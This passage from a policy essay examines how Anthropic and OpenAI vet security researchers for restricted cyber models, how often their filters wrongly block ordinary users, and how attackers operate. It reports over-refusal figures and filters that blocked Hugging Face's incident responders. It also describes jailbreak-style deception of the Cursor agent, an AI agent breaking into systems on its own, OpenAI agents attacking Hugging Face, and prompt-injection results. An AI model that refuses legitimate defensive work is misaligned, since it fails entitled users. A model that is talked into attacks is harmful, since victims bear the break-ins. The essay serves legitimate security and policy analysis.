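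That answer works well for the legal promise, which leaves every filter in place and gives an impostor no new abilities. It works less well for the technical promise, because a developer would have to let suspicious accounts continue while it found out who was behind them, and by then an impostor might have a working jailbreak. Vetting researchers in advance reduces this risk, but approved people can also misuse or leak their access, as the contractor's role in the Mythos Preview leak showed.

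According to one reply to Nardo's essay, giving outsiders special access would add little risk if there were roughly one outsider for every five employees with that access. This assumes that the outsiders are about as trustworthy as the employees and protect their logins about as well.

Developers can also supervise access, as Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI did at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. They supplied models for a public testing event through interfaces that did not ban people for inappropriate prompts. Participants worked on secure laptops and reported flaws through an agreed process. An impostor could have learned a technique at the event, but could not have kept the unmoderated access afterwards.

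The danger also depends on what the researcher is testing. A person gains almost nothing by getting a chatbot to insult people, but may gain a great deal by getting it to explain how to make a pathogen. A developer could promise not to suspend accounts for tests of bias, privacy or flattery, and still require vetting for tests involving biology or hacking. OpenAI already asks researchers to apply before they test its models for biological risk in a bounty campaign, but it hasn't promised not to suspend the accounts of those who test for less dangerous flaws.

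## Builders, small firms and countries outside the programmes

Most people who use AI models never apply for special access. They use the public version and may learn about its restrictions only when it declines a request. Some could get more access by applying, while others do work that the programmes don't cover. Anthropic and OpenAI publish enough of their rules to work out what access four invented applicants would get.

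### Four applicants

| Applicant | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Bug hunter who works alone | Defense Access, including Mythos 5.2 | Daybreak Blue, with fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| Six-person firm that sells a security scanner | Defense Access for the scanner, if customers can't prompt the model | Nothing for the scanner under Daybreak; a separate partner programme |
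| European utility | Any tier, but the highest requires a review with the US government | Any tier, if OpenAI offers Daybreak in its region |
| App builder with a harmless request that a filter blocks | An answer from an older model | A refusal, an error message or an answer from another model |

The bug hunter finds flaws in companies' software and reports them for a reward. She can apply to Anthropic from a paid plan, and Anthropic's rules allow independent bounty work. On the Pro plan she would have to use credits to run Mythos. Defense Access lets her check whether a flaw is real, but only the Red Team tier allows exploit development, and only organisations can join it. She may therefore be unable to collect a reward from a company that won't pay without seeing a working attack.

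OpenAI is stricter about how she logs in. She needs two secure ways to sign in, and at least one must be a physical security key, a small device that proves her identity. A passkey saved on her phone doesn't count, and OpenAI currently rejects two models of key by name. These rules make her access much harder to steal, but she has to buy a key, and if she loses every sign-in method and recovery key, she may lose the account permanently.

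If Anthropic turns her down, she can still use the public models and can reapply after seven days. If she fails OpenAI's identity check, she can try again only if the site offers another attempt, and support staff can't override the decision or tell her what the check found. OpenAI has also removed some approved individuals' access because of a fault in its own verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access.

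The six-person firm wants to build its scanner on a restricted model. Anthropic would have to approve the firm's internal use first, then each product separately. A scanner that returns a finished report could qualify, but one that lets customers ask about the findings in a chat box probably couldn't, because customers aren't allowed to direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic also requires data retention for such products, which the firm would have to explain to the customers whose code it scans. If Anthropic met its targets, the two approvals would take about nine days. The firm can't edit or withdraw the product application after submitting it.

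OpenAI doesn't let customers resell Daybreak or put it inside a product. It refers firms with outside customers to its Daybreak Partner Program, but its help page doesn't give that programme's criteria. Two large security vendors, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, were among Daybreak's early users, according to *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* (Ticong, August 2026).

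If both companies refused, the firm could still build a basic scanner on a public model. Since releasing Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic has let the public version look for flaws in source code, according to paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), a technology blog post. That scanner would do worse on compiled programs and on proving that a flaw is exploitable, because Fable 5.1 passed those requests to an older model.

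The European utility has better prospects, since Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to use Defense Access. If it employs its own testers, it can apply for Red Team Access and cite its listing in a sector registry as part of its evidence. To test its grid control systems, it would probably need the Specialized tier, and Anthropic sets no target waiting time for that tier. It would have to describe the tests that Red Team Access doesn't allow, and US officials would presumably see at least part of that description.

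Data retention is a bigger worry for a utility than for most customers, because records of its security work also describe its weak points. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic keeps data for 30 days unless the customer has an exemption. A system that stores the records on the customer's own infrastructure is still in private testing with companies such as Salesforce and Stripe. For now, customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock can't join the programme without a retention exemption.

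The utility also has to consider politics. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its help page doesn't list the excluded ones. In June the Commerce Department's ban on foreign users led to everyone losing access to Mythos 5. At about that time BT became the first British company to announce that it had joined Glasswing, according to *The AI cyber wars are hotting up* from ICAEW, the English accountants' institute. Like NATO, BT could apparently keep using Mythos Preview, but it could hardly count on getting the next model.

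The app builder isn't a security specialist and only wants to protect her app. If she asks Fable 5.2 for a plan to make it harder to attack, a filter may treat the request as hacking, as happened in an outside test that Le Goff describes in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*. In that test, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the answer instead. The builder can reword her request or switch to Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work. Vetting wouldn't help her much, because the programme is for people who regularly do security work, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model freely.

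When OpenAI blocks a request, it may return an error to the developer's program, and a feature of her app will then fail unless she has written code to handle the error. OpenAI tells approved Daybreak customers to contact Support when it blocks a clearly defensive request. Its Daybreak help pages don't describe a similar route for people who haven't applied.

### How often the filters block ordinary users

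Anthropic has published more about its filters than OpenAI has in its Daybreak rules, which give no block rate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average when the model came out in June. In September the company said that Fable 5.1 would interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less often per session. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1.

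Between the last two versions, blocks on cybersecurity requests fell by about 60%, blocks on biology requests by about 40%, and blocks overall by 55%. If those two subjects account for nearly all blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity.

Anthropic measured the 55% in its chat app, Claude Code and Cowork, its agent for office work. That list doesn't include the API, which most apps would use to reach the model. The figure also covers all blocks, so it doesn't show how many were mistakes, and Le Goff points out that it doesn't give any one person's chance of a refusal. If the two cuts compounded, the share of sessions with a block would have fallen from just under 5% to just under 1%. That estimate is rough because the June figure counted sessions and the later ones counted interruptions or blocks. An average also hides big differences between users, since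 a developer who works on login systems might run into the filters every week while someone who drafts letters may never see them.

When safeguards wrongly block a request, a weaker model takes over and the user gets somewhat worse results. Anthropic's September results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long computer tasks, give an idea of how much worse. Mythos 5.1 solved 60.9% of the tasks and Fable 5.1 solved 55.8%, although they are the same underlying model. The gap is equivalent to three or four of the 66 tasks, which covered subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs. paddo notes that none was about hacking. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could explain part of the gap, but Anthropic attributed it to tasks on which its earlier cyber safeguards had stepped in. Newer safeguards should have a smaller effect.

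The replacement model can also be less secure. Fable 5.1's system card covers tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In one test with a strong attacker, the filters sent 64% of requests to a replacement model. All the successful attacks were on those requests, and none were on the 2,826 that Fable answered itself. Most apps will see few such deliberately hostile requests, but a builder whose agent reads customers' emails should check the behaviour of both the replacement model and the one she chose.

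### Missing figures on approval

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many people apply to its cyber programme, what share it approves, or the size and location of the organisations it admits. Anthropic gives target waiting times but not actual ones, though it says Red Team reviews are running late. OpenAI gives no target and says timing depends on its review.

The publicly known participants are mostly large, but famous companies are also more likely to announce that they have joined. Nobody outside the two companies can test the charge that they turn small firms away, because the published rules show only who may apply and what evidence they need. If the companies published quarterly figures for applications, approvals and median waits, broken down by country and size of organisation, they would settle much of the argument without revealing security secrets.

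### The case against restriction

In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its security team had more than 17,000 attack events to analyse, according to LeMagIT's *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité*. Kumari explains in *Decoded* that the commercial models the team tried kept blocking the work because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards on the attacking models for a test, so the attacker worked under fewer restrictions than the defenders.

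The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face now advises others to have a capable model of their own tested and ready before an incident.

CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* quotes Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, who argued that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", need more powerful models without restrictions. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and research fellow at King's College London, said that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage". The incident is good evidence that filters can fail a real defender when it most needs help, but weaker evidence against vetted access, because OpenAI let Hugging Face into its programme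 soon afterwards. Hugging Face also hosts open models and benefits when people use them.

Some security analysts already prefer open-weight models for certain jobs. LeMagIT reports that Anna Pham of the security firm Huntress gave the same malware task to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Claude finished faster, but Kimi made fewer than half as many tool calls and found a technical marker that Claude had missed. This was one task, and Sonnet is not Anthropic's strongest line, but the result suggests that defenders without special access can still do useful work.

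Small firms can also object on competition grounds. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell security tools while deciding which other toolmakers may use their best models. Any customer on Claude's Enterprise plan can scan its code with Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, without joining the verification programme. OpenAI's Daybreak plugin for Codex, its coding agent, scans code continuously and prepares patches. The six-person firm would compete with these products while one of the companies selling them set the prices it paid and reviewed its application.

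The restrictions on products make sense for safety, because a firm that let its customers prompt Mythos freely would give unvetted people access to it. Claude Security follows a similar rule, and its customers get Mythos's findings but can't prompt it. The firm's disadvantage therefore comes less from the rule than from having to ask a competitor for permission.

Other countries worry mainly about dependence. Hurel argued in her June commentary for RUSI that gatekeeping excludes every country except the United States and will push governments towards open-weight and national models. Several were already moving in that direction. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. A group of British firms including BAE Systems plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Latin American countries have Latam-GPT.

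Her description fits the US government's early preview and the June ban better than it fits the company programmes. Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries by June, and Anthropic's cyber rules don't mention nationality. Access for biology was more restricted. In September only US organisations could join Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, according to paddo.

### What attackers were using in November

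If attackers can do without restricted models, restriction mostly inconveniences defenders. The best public evidence on this is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post of 24 November by three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs AI agents through a break-in and that other people wrote for authorised security testing. The most prominent one, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

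Attackers run the frameworks on cheap open models or on commercial models that resellers illegally sell access to. The NCSC had earlier forecast that most attackers would rely on commercial and open-source models in the years to 2027.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the frameworks mostly exploit leaked or default passwords, weak APIs and badly configured systems, rather than new or even known software flaws. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack in Argentina, recounted by Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker chose a healthcare organisation and told an AI agent to find a way in, with no further guidance. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and used an SQL injection, a trick that slips database commands into an ordinary input.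 Loui said many groups use older open models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

This account supports the critics in one respect, because the attackers didn't need Mythos and keeping it from the public did not prevent these attacks. But it also weakens the claim that outsiders need Mythos to defend themselves, because the NCSC thinks basic good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A small firm will stop more of these attacks by replacing its leaked passwords and closing unused services than by getting a better model alone.

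The supporters' case is weaker too, because Glasswing members look for flaws in software, and repairing those flaws does nothing about a password that somebody left in a public file. Each organisation has to fix that kind of weakness itself.

The NCSC can only describe the attacks it hears about. It notes that the frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, and that future ones may be stealthier. A skilled group with a stronger model might already be avoiding notice, in which case the November account would understate how sophisticated attackers' tools are.

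Attackers also use closed models. Hurel cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercial model and its own supporting software to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that in August 2026 hackers persuaded the AI coding agent Cursor that a break-in was a simulation and used it to attack seven companies. If developers removed the filters for everyone, as some critics want, such attackers wouldn't need to deceive the AI.

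### Whether the head start reaches outsiders

Supporters of restriction argue that it also benefits people outside the programmes. If a large company uses Mythos to find a flaw in widely used software, the repair reaches everyone who installs the update. In late October 2026, governments and companies rushed out fixes for two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on. People had found the flaws with the help of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. The flaws might have let an attacker control a web server without a password. The article doesn't identify the model involved, so the discovery can't be credited to a restricted programme, but the repair protects outsiders in the way supporters describe.

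The benefit depends on people installing the update. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so anybody who is slow to install it may be worse off than before. Fast patching has risks too, and Johnson reports that American policymakers are looking at outages that seem to result partly from widespread patching of AI-found flaws. A bank with a large technical department can test an update overnight, but the European utility may have to wait until it can safely shut down equipment. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the British technology trade body, the NCSC also sees poorly protected organisations falling further behind those that defend themselves with AI.

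The head start lasts only until attackers can get an equally good model. Hurel writes that the usual estimate that open-weight models lag by some months rests on disputed data. She adds that the gap on hacking tests has narrowed sharply, though closed models were still better at the hardest exploitation. Anthropic forecast in June that rivals could match Mythos as early as this month. Most of the open-source flaws it had reported were still unpatched at the start of November.

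However, the closed models have also improved, so their developers now have new capabilities to withhold. With their safeguards off, OpenAI's Astra models can take over even AISI's hardest simulated network. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that this doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. An outsider with ordinary defences therefore has good reason to want the Astra filters kept on for strangers, even if they sometimes block her own work.

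Since April, access to Mythos has widened from about 50 organisations to include individual researchers who pass Anthropic's checks. Not having Mythos also matters less than it did. On Anthropic's test of 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. Opus 5.5, which anybody can buy, found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled, or about 150 fewer flaws. The two models are roughly equal on Anthropic's other hacking evaluations, according to a footnote that Mediasat cites.

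The main difference between insiders and outsiders is now the safeguards. The complaint that a few large American firms had all the access was largely fair in April but less so in December. Those still left out are mainly people who sell products that let customers prompt the model, individuals who want to write exploits, and anyone in a region that OpenAI doesn't serve.

### Possible remedies

Security products built on restricted models would help the most people soonest. A firm with no security staff can't do much with Mythos, but it can read a report that ranks the firm's security flaws by urgency. The developer or an approved firm controls the prompts, so customers never handle the unrestricted model. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, told CNA that developers should move from uniform refusals towards "controlled capability allocation", and such products are one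 way to do that. However, developers might keep this market for themselves. They could reduce that risk by publishing the criteria for partner programmes and by giving outside firms access to new models on the same day that their own security products get it.

Funding for open-source maintainers would do the most for people who never apply for access, because a repair in a shared program reaches everyone who updates it. It would also help with the slowest step, since AI now finds flaws much faster than volunteers can fix them. The $4 million that Anthropic gave open-source security organisations in April would come to about $790 for each of the 5,087 flaws it had reported to maintainers by November. That would cover a fix that takes an hour but not one that takes weeks of work and testing. More money for maintainers wouldn't prevent the attacks that the NCSC described, which depend on passwords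 and settings. To prevent those, a small firm needs plain advice and somebody to carry it out.

Publishing criteria takes little effort, and some are already public. Hurel asks who sets the tiers, on what criteria, and what recourse people have if they are excluded. Anthropic's criteria for its Red Team tier are clear enough that even a small testing firm can see exactly which documents it needs. OpenAI lists broader factors, including an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which a company that protects millions of customers can show far more easily than a six-person firm can. OpenAI could also list the regions it excludes, so that people there don't buy a security key needlessly.

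Neither company's cyber rules describe a way to appeal to someone who can change the decision. Anthropic's invitation to reapply after a week helps applicants who know what went wrong much more than those who can only guess. Detailed explanations could teach impostors how to pass, but a company could safely tell applicants whether the problem was their identity, their evidence or their intended use. The case for a human reviewer is strongest when the company made the mistake, as OpenAI did with the users it asked to verify again.

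Hugging Face's experience also suggests that the programmes need an emergency route. Anthropic's two-day target is fast for paperwork, but it is 32 times as long as the agent in Argentina needed to break in. A developer could approve national incident-response teams and established security firms in advance, and let them vouch for a victim within an hour. Until a developer does this, an outsider who wants AI help during an attack has to be approved beforehand or keep an open-weight model ready.
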